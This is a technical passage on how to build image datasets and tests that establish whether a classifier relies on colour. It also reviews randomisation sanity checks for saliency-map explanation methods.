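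Kim and colleagues gave each test image one of the ten mean colours at random. About one digit in ten then keeps its training colour, so a classifier that uses only colour should score about 10%. If the colours are reassigned so that no digit keeps its own, that classifier should score zero. *Deephys* (2023) uses such a permuted set alongside two others, one with new colours and one in which every colour shifts by the same amount. The new colours were not paired with any class in training, so testing with them can show that a network depends on the old colours but not which class it links to each one.

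Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models*, use a continuous hue on a scale from 0 to 1. For digit $d$, they draw it from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05:

$$h \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\tfrac{d}{10} + 0.05,\; 0.05^2\right).$$

The means run from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1. Hue is a circle, with red at both 0 and 1, so the digits 0 and 9 are also neighbours. Each mean is two standard deviations from the next, so about 32% of the hues land closer to a neighbour's mean than to their own. A classifier using only hue could therefore identify the digit at most about 68% of the time, while shape identifies it almost always. A network trained on these images can be more accurate by using shape, so an experimenter who wants a colour-dependent classifier should choose a smaller standard deviation.

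In another version, Monteiro and colleagues drew 1% of the hues at random from the whole scale, so every combination of digit and hue has at least a few examples. An experimenter can sample the rare combinations more often to make a set in which hue and digit are unrelated.

### Sets whose factors vary one at a time

Experimenters can control the colour of handwritten digits but not the handwriting, whereas computer-generated sets can offer control over every factor. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) contains 737,280 small images of a white square, ellipse or heart, with exactly one image for each combination of shape, 6 sizes, 40 orientations and 32 × 32 positions. To vary colour as well, Scimeca and colleagues added red, green and blue copies, which brought the set to 2,949,120 images.

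*3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) contains 480,000 rendered scenes that already vary in colour. They cover every combination of ten floor hues, ten wall hues, ten object hues, eight sizes, four shapes and fifteen viewing angles. An experimenter can therefore tie the label to the object's hue in one set and to the wall's hue in another without rendering new images. Every scene with a red object has a counterpart that differs only in having a blue object, so comparing a classifier's predictions on the two tests directly whether its decision depends on colour.

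Schuessler and colleagues designed the image generator Two4Two for studies with human participants. It renders two abstract animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of four spine blocks and four leg blocks. One pair of legs is moved inwards on Peeky and outwards on Stretchy. The user sets the colours of the animal and the background, the roundness of the blocks, and the animal's pose and position. The program also supplies a mask of the animal. Unlike Two4Two, CLEVR-XAI is not meant for planting misleading cues.

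In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) added a hard-to-see colour cue to images of two kinds of animal, Peekies and Stretchies. The position of the legs runs from 0 to 1, and between 0.48 and 0.52 both animals are equally likely. Colour helped to tell them apart only in and around this range, where Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. Further out, colour gradually became unrelated to the class. The roundness of the animals' blocks also correlated with the class overall, but didn't help in the ambiguous range.

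Changing one factor at a time showed how much the trained network relied on each. Changing the leg position flipped 41.7% of predictions, changing the animal's colour flipped 7.1%, and changing the block shape flipped 3.9%. Changing the background colour, which had no connection with the class, flipped 2.6%. The background flips went in no consistent direction, but a linear fit to the change in animal colour explained 75% of the variation in the network's score. The network therefore used the planted colour as a minor cue, and an explanation method that ranked colour far below the legs would be correct.

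### Photographs in which colour is informative

In *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022) selected three groups of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They expected shape to distinguish the 12 classes of one group, texture the 14 classes of another and colour the 17 classes of a third. To check this, they made versions of the photographs, each meant to keep only one of these properties. For colour, they split each image into waves of different frequencies and shifted the waves at random, which destroys the outlines but preserves the overall colours.

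In a study with 109 participants, people who saw only the colour versions of the images chose the right class in 46.5% of trials with the colour group (5.9% expected from guessing). They were right in 16.8% of trials with the shape group (8.3% from guessing) and 11.1% with the texture group (7.1% from guessing). Colour clearly helped people more with the images that Ge and colleagues selected for the colour group.

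This doesn't establish what a network trained on the original photographs would use. On the colour group, a network trained on colour versions reached 82% accuracy, but one trained on shape versions still reached 70%. The shape group is also a poor colour-free control, because a network trained on its colour versions reached 71%, far more than people did. Some of that accuracy may come from texture, since shifting the waves does not change their strength. These sets are useful for finding realistic tasks in which colour could matter, but they do not provide a ground truth.

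Ge and colleagues also found colour to be the most useful property in a collection of bird photographs, where the species have similar outlines and feathers, and for the military vehicles in a set of toy-like vehicle images, where they are always green. Later tests of heatmaps use altered bird photographs. Colour also separates some traffic signs with the same outline. In many countries, a red-rimmed disc marks a prohibition and a blue disc marks an instruction. A stop sign is both red and octagonal, so either cue is enough to identify it. Colour is not a spurious cue here because it is part of a sign's meaning, but a classifier's developers may still want to know whether it would miss a faded stop sign.

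### Conflict images

When colour and shape agree, we can't tell from a correct answer which one the classifier used. A conflict image has the colour of one class and the shape of another, so the two cues lead to different answers. Scimeca and colleagues describe a network trained on a diagonal set with three cues. Given a small blue triangle, it would answer 1 if it used size, 2 if shape and 3 if colour.

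Three kinds of network trained on dSprites with added colours followed colour almost every time, although every cue predicted the training labels equally well. If a network uses only colour, its answers still match the shape in one of every $L$ images of the full grid, where $L$ is the number of classes, because the two cues agree that often by chance. With three classes, this is 33.3%, and two of the three kinds of network scored about that on the other cues.

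Researchers often condense the answers to conflict images into one number. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the formula for shape and texture, and the equivalent for colour is

$$\text{colour share} = \frac{N_{\text{colour}}}{N_{\text{colour}} + N_{\text{shape}}},$$

where $N_{\text{colour}}$ and $N_{\text{shape}}$ count the answers that match each cue. Answers that match neither drop out. A network that gave 8 colour answers, 2 shape answers and 90 others would have a colour share of 80%, although neither cue explains most of its behaviour. The three counts are therefore more informative than the ratio.

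In the most influential conflict images, Geirhos and colleagues (2019) used software to change the texture of photographs so that, for example, an aeroplane had the texture of clocks. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the added texture brought colours and pieces of outline with it, and that it covered the background as well as the object. Either could make texture seem more important than it is. Changing the colour of a plain synthetic shape avoids both problems because the outline and background stay the same. With photographs, an experimenter has to recolour the object without changing its shading or colouring the background.

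According to *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026), conflict images show which cue dominates when two disagree, but not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. This applies to colour too, since a network might follow colour in every conflict and still recognise most objects in grey pictures. Burgert and colleagues prefer to suppress one cue at a time and measure the loss of accuracy. To suppress colour, they convert the image to greyscale or shuffle its red, green and blue channels. A test set can include both conflict images and images with one cue suppressed.

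### The brightness trap

Red and green differ in brightness as well as hue. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) describes the two-colour digits as having strokes in either the red or the green channel, with the other channels empty. The usual formula for greyscale turns pure red into $0.299 \times 255 \approx 76$ and pure green into $0.587 \times 255 \approx 150$. A classifier could therefore separate the two classes by brightness alone.

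*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a similar mistake about rats. They seemed to navigate a maze by slight differences in the colour of its walls, although rats have poor colour vision. Further investigation showed that they were telling the walls apart by the smell of the paint.

Mistaking a brightness cue for a hue cue could make a working explanation method appear to fail. If a classifier uses brightness but the experimenter believes it uses hue, integrated gradients with a greyscale copy as the baseline would correctly show that removing the hue has no effect, and the experimenter would record a failure. This mistake is easy to make with the pet photographs that Kim and colleagues sorted, because the supposed colour cue is the difference between bright and dark coats.

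Sets with more colours have the same problem. At maximum saturation and value, as in a full-strength stroke by Monteiro and colleagues, yellow has a grey level of 226 and blue has one of 29. Shuffling the channels does not help either, because a shuffle that turns pure red into pure green nearly doubles the luminance. Burgert and colleagues say that shuffling leaves intensity unaltered, which is true if intensity means the plain average of the three channels. The grey digits of Arjovsky and colleagues presumably did not keep the brightness difference between red and green. If they had, the network trained on them would have failed on the test set much as the colour network did.

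The simplest way to match the luminance of red and green is to darken the green. Since $76 / 0.587 \approx 130$, the colours (255, 0, 0) and (0, 130, 0) have the same luminance. But their plain averages are 85 and 43, and a network may weight the channels differently from the luminance formula. Less pure colours can match on both measures. For example, the orange-red (228, 89, 67) and the teal (28, 167, 189) each have a luminance of 128 and an average of 128. Their largest channel values still differ, at 228 and 189. Multiplying each image by a random factor, drawn from the same range for both colours, makes that difference an unreliable cue.

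Experimenters can check the colour set by converting it to grey, once with the weighted formula and once with the plain average, and training a new network on each version. If shape is uninformative in that set, neither network should do better than guessing on held-back images. A higher score would mean that brightness or some other overlooked cue still predicts the label.

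## Confirming that the trained classifier uses colour

A network trained on images whose colour predicts the label can learn to use colour, but it may reach the same accuracy in another way. The statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" to describe how many models of the same kind can be equally accurate yet use different information.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on two images, one for each class. The first showed a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge. The second showed a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. They intended all four objects as cues, and the network labelled both images correctly. They then split each image into two, one with only the central object and one with only the object at the edge. Accuracy was 100% on the edge objects and 50% on the central ones. With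 only two central images, 50% means that the network gave both the same answer, so the central shape made no difference. Real classifiers learn from far more than two images, but the example shows that perfect accuracy does not show which cues a network uses. Zhang and colleagues respond by setting a network's weights by hand, whereas experimenters who train their networks have to test which cues they use.

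Scimeca and colleagues describe the problem for a diagonal set, in which colour and shape both predict the label. Let $\Theta_{\text{diag}}$ contain every setting of the weights that labels the diagonal images correctly. Let $\Theta_{\text{colour}}$ and $\Theta_{\text{shape}}$ contain the settings that label every combination of colour and shape by colour, or by shape. Then

$$\Theta_{\text{colour}} \subset \Theta_{\text{diag}}, \qquad \Theta_{\text{shape}} \subset \Theta_{\text{diag}}, \qquad \Theta_{\text{colour}} \cap \Theta_{\text{shape}} = \varnothing.$$

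A network that classifies every diagonal image correctly is in $\Theta_{\text{diag}}$, but it may be in neither of the smaller sets. Scimeca and colleagues also trained networks on photographs of faces in which age, gender and ethnicity all predicted the label. None of the three fully accounted for the networks' accuracy, which suggests that the networks also used a cue nobody had labelled.

When only colour predicts the label in an image set, high accuracy on held-back images cannot come from shape, but it could still come from brightness or from a flaw that the experimenter overlooked. To distinguish these explanations from the use of colour, experimenters change the colours in the test images and see how the network's predictions change.

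### Changing the colours of test images

Experimenters can repaint each object in another class's colour while keeping its luminance. A drop in accuracy then suggests that the network uses hue or saturation, and a prediction that changes with the paint is colour-dependent by definition. This is easy in rendered scenes, but repainting a photograph can leave a rim of the old colour or flatten the shading, and the network may react to these flaws. To check for this, experimenters can repaint some objects in their own colour with the same software. Any accuracy lost on those images comes from the editing.

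Shuffling colours between images gives each object the colour of another object drawn at random from the test set. Each colour remains about as common as before, but it no longer predicts the label. Suppose there are $L$ equally common classes, and the network follows shape in a share $q$ of the images where the two cues disagree and colour in the rest. Its accuracy is then

$$A = \frac{1}{L} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{L}\right) q.$$

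With ten classes, a network that uses only colour scores 10%, and a score of 37% corresponds to a $q$ of 0.3. The network has seen all the colours before, but many combinations of digit and colour are new to it. If it has never seen a three in the colour used for sevens, it may answer neither "three" nor "seven", and the formula would wrongly count that error as reliance on colour.

Converting the images to grey removes hue and saturation. If the classes' colours have equal luminance, a network that uses only colour should drop to chance accuracy. A smaller drop is harder to interpret. The network may normally use colour but switch to shape when colour is missing, so the drop would understate its use of colour. Accuracy may also fall even if the network doesn't use any particular colour as a cue, because the conversion erases the border between two colours of equal luminance. For example,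 an orange-red digit on a teal background of the same luminance would disappear.

Swapping channels keeps the image colourful but makes the colours wrong. *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (Singh, Bay and Mirabile, 2020) uses a swap that turns pure red into blue, blue into green and green into red. If these are the colours of three classes, a network that uses only colour will misclassify every image, and the experimenter can predict each wrong answer. But the swap changes luminance too, so a drop in accuracy could also come from the change in brightness. Neutral grey objects stay the same after the swap.

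A drop in accuracy on grey images can overstate how much a classifier relies on specific colours. Singh and colleagues trained a network to recognise bird species, first with random colour changes and channel swaps and then on the original photographs. It scored 71.5% on the originals and 69.9% after a channel swap, but only 45.4% on grey copies. The specific colours evidently mattered little to this network, so most of the loss in grey must have another cause. The grey copies may have looked unfamiliar to the network or lost the contrast between differently coloured feathers.

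Repainting an object in another class's colour also produces a conflict image, which lets the experimenter count how many wrong answers fall in each class. A drop in accuracy shows only that shape no longer determines the answer. To show that colour does, the experimenter needs answers that match the class whose colour was used. If the images just confuse a network with ten classes, its errors should spread over the nine wrong classes, and about one error in nine would match the colour by chance. Some networks may have a default answer for unfamiliar images, so the experimenter should also check that the answers change when the colour does.

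A second network, trained on the matching set in which only shape predicts the label, helps to estimate how much accuracy falls because the altered images are unfamiliar. Repainting and shuffling should not affect this network's accuracy. If it loses 8 percentage points on grey copies and the colour network loses 75, unfamiliarity probably explains only a small part of the colour network's loss. The comparison is imperfect because the shape network was trained on every combination of colour and shape, so repainted images are closer to its training images than to the colour network's.

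### The spurious score

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, needed networks that definitely relied on a planted cue before they could test whether explanations would detect it. Their cues were a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background, and they added each to the training images of a single class. To measure a network's reliance on a cue, they defined a spurious score. For a network $f$, a cue $c$ and the class $j$ that goes with it, the score is

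$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j}(f) = P_{x:\, f(x) \neq j}\big[f(T_c(x)) = j\big],$$

where $f(x)$ is the predicted class and $T_c(x)$ is the image with the cue added. The calculation uses only images that lack the cue and that the network assigns to another class, because an image already in class $j$ cannot switch to it. Adebayo and colleagues call a network reliant if its score is above 0.85 for any of the cues. They call it normal if its score is below 0.1 for every cue and every class.

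For colour, $T_c$ can repaint the object in the colour of class $j$ at fixed luminance. If a network assigns 500 test images to other classes and 440 of them switch to $j$ after repainting, the score is 440/500 = 0.88, which is above the cut-off for a reliant network. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.91, so 500 images are just enough to conclude that the network is reliant. If 44 of 50 images switched, the score would be the same, but the interval would run from about 0.79 to 0.97.

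Adding a tag leaves the rest of an image unchanged, but recolouring replaces the old colour. A switch in the predicted class may therefore come from losing evidence for the old class as well as from gaining evidence for the new one. This matters most with two classes, since any image that is no longer assigned to one must be assigned to the other. A network that labels anything odd "green" would get a high score for green without using that colour. Its score for red would be near zero, so the experimenter should compute the score for each class and expect all of them to be high.

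### Networks that use both cues

Many networks will score between 0.1 and 0.85. Adebayo and colleagues analysed only networks outside this range, but the two cutoffs don't follow from the formula. A network can score below 0.1 even if it uses colour in every decision.

Suppose a network chooses between classes $j$ and $k$ by adding up evidence from colour and shape. The colour evidence has a fixed strength $a$, while the shape evidence $s(x)$ is stronger for clearly drawn objects. In an ordinary image of class $k$, both cues favour $k$, and the two class scores differ by

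$$S_j - S_k = -a - s(x).$$

Repainting the object in the colour of class $j$ reverses the first term:

$$S_j - S_k = a - s(x).$$

The prediction switches only if $s(x)$ is smaller than $a$. If $s(x)$ is spread evenly between 0 and 10, a network with a colour strength of 5 has a spurious score of 0.5, and one with a strength of 0.8 has a score of 0.08. The second network would pass as normal, although repainting changes the difference between its class scores by 1.6 in every image. The spurious score also depends on the test images, because predictions for poorly drawn objects switch more easily. Reporting the average change in the class scores alongside the spurious score would reveal a weak but constant influence of colour.

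The network that Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues trained on rendered animals seems to be such a case. Changing an animal's colour shifted the network's score fairly consistently but flipped only 7.1% of predictions. The share of flipped predictions is not quite the same measure as the spurious score, but this network would probably have counted as normal under a cut-off of 0.1.

If colour is an unreliable cue, a network may use another cue as well. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) reports that a network favoured a low-level cue over a high-level one when both were equally present. When the experimenters added false patterns to the low-level cue, the network also used the high-level one. The type of network also matters. Of the networks that Scimeca and colleagues trained on coloured shapes, only a 20-layer ResNet (a common convolutional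 design) picked up size, shape and orientation as well as colour.

If a network uses both cues, an explanation in terms of colour alone is incomplete, and there is no agreed way to grade it. The experimenter can retrain with a more reliable colour cue until the score passes 0.85, or keep several networks with different scores and check whether an explanation method gives colour more weight as the score rises.

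### Colour reliance in ordinary classifiers

The same interventions can measure how much classifiers depend on colour without a planted colour cue. Singh and colleagues trained networks on six photo datasets in natural colour, some from random weights and others after pretraining on ImageNet. They tested the networks on the original images, on grey copies and on copies with swapped colour channels. The table gives the accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet on four of the datasets. The last, STL-10, has ten broad classes.

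| Collection | Starting point | Original | Grey | Channels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | Random weights | 92.0% | 16.9% | 9.7% |
| Flowers | ImageNet | 97.4% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Birds | Random weights | 61.4% | 12.4% | 6.0% |
| Birds | ImageNet | 77.4% | 31.0% | 17.6% |
| Pets | Random weights | 68.6% | 47.8% | 31.8% |
| Pets | ImageNet | 88.5% | 72.1% | 61.6% |
| STL-10 | Random weights | 70.3% | 64.1% | 52.5% |
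| STL-10 | ImageNet | 88.1% | 80.6% | 73.5% |

Three other network designs gave similar results, and Singh and colleagues conclude that how much a network relies on colour depends more on the image collection than on the architecture. Some of the accuracy loss probably occurs because the altered images differ from the training images. Both changes shifted the distribution of channel values most for the flowers and birds, where accuracy also fell most. The channel swap shifted it further than the grey conversion in every collection, which may be why it reduced accuracy more. But this shift cannot explain all of the loss, because networks with ImageNet training lost much less accuracy on the same grey flowers.

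In 2025, Burgert and colleagues compared the effects of suppressing colour, texture and shape in 800 photographs from 16 everyday categories. They tested 12 networks and 20 people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. They suppressed colour by converting the photographs to grey, and texture by smoothing fine detail with a filter that preserves edges. They suppressed shape by cutting each photograph into a grid and shuffling the pieces, using a 3 × 3 grid to disrupt the overall outline and a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well.

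A 50-layer ResNet with basic training kept 92% of its original accuracy when the photographs were grey, 80% after smoothing, 83% after the 3 × 3 shuffle and 28% after the 6 × 6 shuffle. The 12 networks kept between 86% and 99% of their accuracy in grey, and people lost almost none of theirs. Burgert and colleagues had chosen most of the photographs because a ResNet classified them with high confidence, so the networks might depend more on colour for harder pictures.

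They then examined all 1,000 ImageNet classes separately. In 94.2% of them, the network lost more accuracy from the 6 × 6 shuffle than from the conversion to grey, which means it depended more on local shape than on colour. The exceptions that depended unusually strongly on colour include sunglasses, ladles and coffeepots, which people would not expect to recognise by colour.

The 94.2% figure comes from comparing a severe distortion with a mild one. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, so Burgert and colleagues drew only those edges over intact photographs as a control. With an 8 × 8 grid, the basic ResNet scored 54% with the edges alone and 7% after real shuffling. The edges could account for up to half of the loss at that grid size. The small loss on grey images is firmer evidence, because the conversion removes hue completely. It shows that these networks can usually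 classify images without colour, though they might still follow colour when it conflicts with other cues.

These results are part of a dispute about texture that goes back to the shape-and-texture conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues (2019). According to *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), networks trained on ImageNet showed a texture bias of 57.1% to 82.8%, depending on the architecture, while people chose almost exclusively by shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* reports that the 1,280 conflict images were made from only 160 shape images and 48 texture images.

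Burgert and colleagues argue that the supposed texture bias may have been reliance on local shape, since the added textures contained pieces of outline. They also point out that the human participants answered by clicking on object silhouettes, which may have made them favour shape. In their own study, participants clicked on words instead.

Their evidence against a texture bias has its own weakness. By their measurements, smoothing left about half of the texture in a photograph, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The network may have performed well on smoothed photographs partly because much of the texture remained. Both results could also be right, because the cue a network follows when cues conflict need not be the one it relies on most in ordinary recognition.

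Colour matters more in some other fields. To compare collections with different numbers of classes, Burgert and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and the original accuracy as 1:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{suppressed}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}.$$

In a two-class task, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 70% gives a relative accuracy of 0.5, because the classifier has lost half of its advantage over guessing. By this measure, converting images to grey substantially reduced accuracy on most of the medical collections, but not on chest X-rays, which are already grey. It also notably reduced accuracy on satellite images.

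Results can differ even for the same photographs. Burgert and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet lost little accuracy on greyscale images from five collections, including the flowers that Singh and colleagues had used. The smaller network of Singh and colleagues was also pretrained on ImageNet, but it lost a third of its accuracy on those flowers. A measurement of colour reliance therefore applies to one trained network and one set of images, and experimenters should repeat it on the network whose explanations they plan to test.

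Grey can also be a cue in its own right. Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, tested six detectors that score images from 0 (a real photograph) to 1 (generated by AI). For each detector $C$ and change $T$, they computed the score shift

$$\Delta_T(x) = C(T(x)) - C(x).$$

When images were converted to grey, the average score that a detector called SPAI gave generated images fell from 0.87 to almost zero, and its average for real photographs fell from 0.12 to almost zero. If the conversion had only made images harder to judge, both averages should have moved towards 0.5. Ricker and colleagues suggest that SPAI's training data included grey photographs, from which it learned to associate a lack of colour with real images. Another detector, RINE, shifted less in the same direction, and its average for generated images fell from 0.76 to 0.42. The scores of a third, B-Free, barely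 changed.

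## Randomisation checks and what they leave untested

Once experimenters have a network that demonstrably uses colour, they can compare its explanations with the known cue. Some methods are not worth making this comparison for, because their heatmaps barely depend on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two checks that identify such methods without knowledge of the cue. Experimenters either replace the network's learned weights with random numbers or retrain the network on shuffled labels. If the heatmaps stay the same, the method cannot reveal what the network learned, about colour or anything else.

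### Random weights and shuffled labels

For the weight check, the experimenter computes a heatmap with the trained network, then gives the output layer random weights and computes the heatmap for the same image again. The experimenter repeats this down the network, layer by layer, until no learned weights remain. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 17 steps for Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet photographs. They also tested small networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

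They compared each new map with the original in several ways. Spearman's rank correlation ranks the pixels of each map by attribution and correlates the two rankings, so it is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. They calculated it with both signed and absolute attributions. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two maps, and another measure compares the directions of their edges. As a baseline, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and all the measures were within 0.002 of zero.

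Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the network's weights became random, but guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps did not. For an X-ray used to estimate a child's bone age, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for a trained network and one with entirely random weights.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After several blocks of Inception v3 were randomised, a bird's shape was still recognisable in their maps, and the maps' absolute values still had a high rank correlation with the originals. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

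For the label check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it reproduced more than 95% of them. Such a network has to memorise its training images and does no better than guessing on new ones. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly, but for a handwritten zero they still gave positive values to most of the digit. Integrated gradients changed sign in many places, but the digit was still clear enough that an analyst could take the map for a legitimate explanation. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass the checks and that guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM fail.

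### How a picture of the input survives

An edge detector marks sharp transitions in an image without using a network or labels, so neither check can alter its output. Adebayo and colleagues found that this output closely resembles some heatmaps. It can also look like a good explanation, because the objects people consider relevant have edges.

A method that does use the network can behave in much the same way. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter $w$ over a grey image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The derivative of its output $l$ at pixel $(i, j)$ is

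$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km},$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. In an evenly coloured region, the filter is active everywhere or nowhere, so every pixel has the same derivative. Near an edge the pattern of activity changes, and the derivative changes with it. The edge can therefore show up in the map even if the filter is random.

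Guided backpropagation goes further and approximately reproduces the image. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved this for a small network with random weights. For each image patch $y$, the ordinary gradient adds up the filters that respond to the patch, each multiplied by a random output weight. About half of these output weights are negative, so the sum is noise. Guided backpropagation drops the negative ones and in effect averages the filters that respond to the patch. If the filters' weights come from a normal distribution with standard deviation $c$, that average points towards the patch itself:

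$$\mathbb{E}\big[w \cdot \mathbf{1}[w^T y > 0]\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}.$$

Together, the patches in a guided backpropagation map approximate the original image, whichever class the user asks about. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand 3 × 3 colour filters are enough for a close match. They found that the maps were almost the same for different classes in a trained network too.

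The recovered patches include the red, green and blue values, so a guided backpropagation map of a red object could have high values in its red channel even if the network had learned nothing.

Integrated gradients retain the image because the formula multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and its baseline. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that such a multiplier carries the input's structure into the map and leads to similar results whatever the network's weights.

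Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied to an earlier version of the weight check in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. They noted that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical handwritten digit are black and that, with a black baseline, these pixels get zero attribution from any network. The shared zeros inflate the rank correlation between the trained and the random network's maps. Two random positive maps with zeros in the same half of their pixels have a correlation above 0.8. When they left out the black pixels, the correlation between the two networks' maps dropped to about 0.4. Two random vectors multiplied by the same digit also correlate at 0.42, so the network's weights probably contributed nothing to the remaining correlation.

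When they kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation fell to zero even with no pixels excluded. They present this as evidence of a defect in the check, not as proof that integrated gradients are trustworthy. Anyone using a greyscale baseline to test for colour dependence needs the signs anyway.

### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the images may be why a map doesn't change when the network is randomised. A handwritten digit, for example, is the only thing in its picture, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may do so too. The two maps would then be similar even if the method worked perfectly.

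They express this as a causal diagram with four variables: the task $T$, the image $X$, the network $M$ (trained or random) and the map $S$. The map depends on the network and on the image. The task affects both, since it determines what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter examines. It is therefore a confounder, a common cause that can distort the apparent effect of the network on the map. The usual remedy is to compare the trained and the random network within each task, and then to average over the tasks in which the image could occur:

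$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big[S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big]\, P(T = t \mid X = x),$$

where $M_t$ is the network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is the random one. Adebayo and colleagues had considered only ordinary tasks. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial ones in which a trained network should look at something other than the whole visible object.

In one task, Yona and Greenfeld deleted the bottom half of about one digit in two and trained a network to recognise the damaged digits. On an intact digit, the trained network's guided backpropagation map clearly differed from a random network's. In another task, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy, and each network's maps highlighted the object it had to name. In a third, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as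 an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The trained network was about 77% accurate, and its maps highlighted only the relevant photograph. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both succeeded in these tests, so Yona and Greenfeld think the randomisation check gives no reason to prefer either. They suspect that the check is too weak to separate most methods.

Their evidence consists of example maps judged by eye, without similarity scores. It also fits the theory that guided backpropagation recovers the input image. Nie and colleagues note that a trained network's filters may not respond to some patches at all, and guided backpropagation would leave those patches out. So the method could omit an object that the network has learned to ignore and still reproduce everything else regardless of the class. Its success on pairs of objects would be of little use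 to someone with an ordinary photograph of a single object.

### Noise and unchanged layers

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the weight-randomisation check disagrees with another common test, occlusion, in which the experimenter covers the regions that a map ranks highest and measures how far the class's probability falls. Guided backpropagation scored worse than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients when the top layers were randomised, but better than all three in the occlusion test. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also did well in the occlusion test.

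The occlusion test can misjudge saliency maps for classifiers that rely on colour. It covered each region with a patch from a blurred copy of the photograph, because blurring removes texture but preserves the colours. A classifier that relied on an object's average colour would hardly react, so a map that correctly marked the object would look unfaithful.

Binder and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the similarity measure. For two patches $A$ and $B$, one factor of the SSIM is

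$$\frac{c + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B)}{c + \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B)},$$

where $c$ is a constant. If the patches are unrelated noise, their covariance is zero and this factor is small. A program that ignored the network and drew fresh noise each time would therefore achieve an almost perfect score. The gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which may explain some of their success.

Randomising from the top also leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the intact lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should give that pixel a low value both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Binder and colleagues proved that if one of two equally large groups of activations is at least ten times as strong as the other, the weak group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution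 from the strong group under random weights. Some networks, such as ResNets, also have skip connections that carry signals past a layer unchanged. In a 34-layer ResNet, the class scores remained clearly correlated with the original scores after one layer was randomised. A faithful map should then stay similar too, which would worsen its result on the check.

Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should respond to the network's weights. They recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether an explanation does, not to rank the methods that pass.

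Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the check in two ways. The "smooth" version averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of an image before comparing them, and randomises the layers from the bottom up. The averaging made gradient-based methods look worse and barely affected guided backpropagation. The largest difference between methods shrank from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

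The "efficient" version dispenses with similarity measures. Hedström and colleagues sort a map's attributions into bins by size, calculate the share $p_i$ in each bin and measure how evenly the values spread over the bins by the entropy $\xi$. The score $q$ is the relative rise in entropy from the original map $e$ to the map $\hat{e}$ of a completely random network:

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

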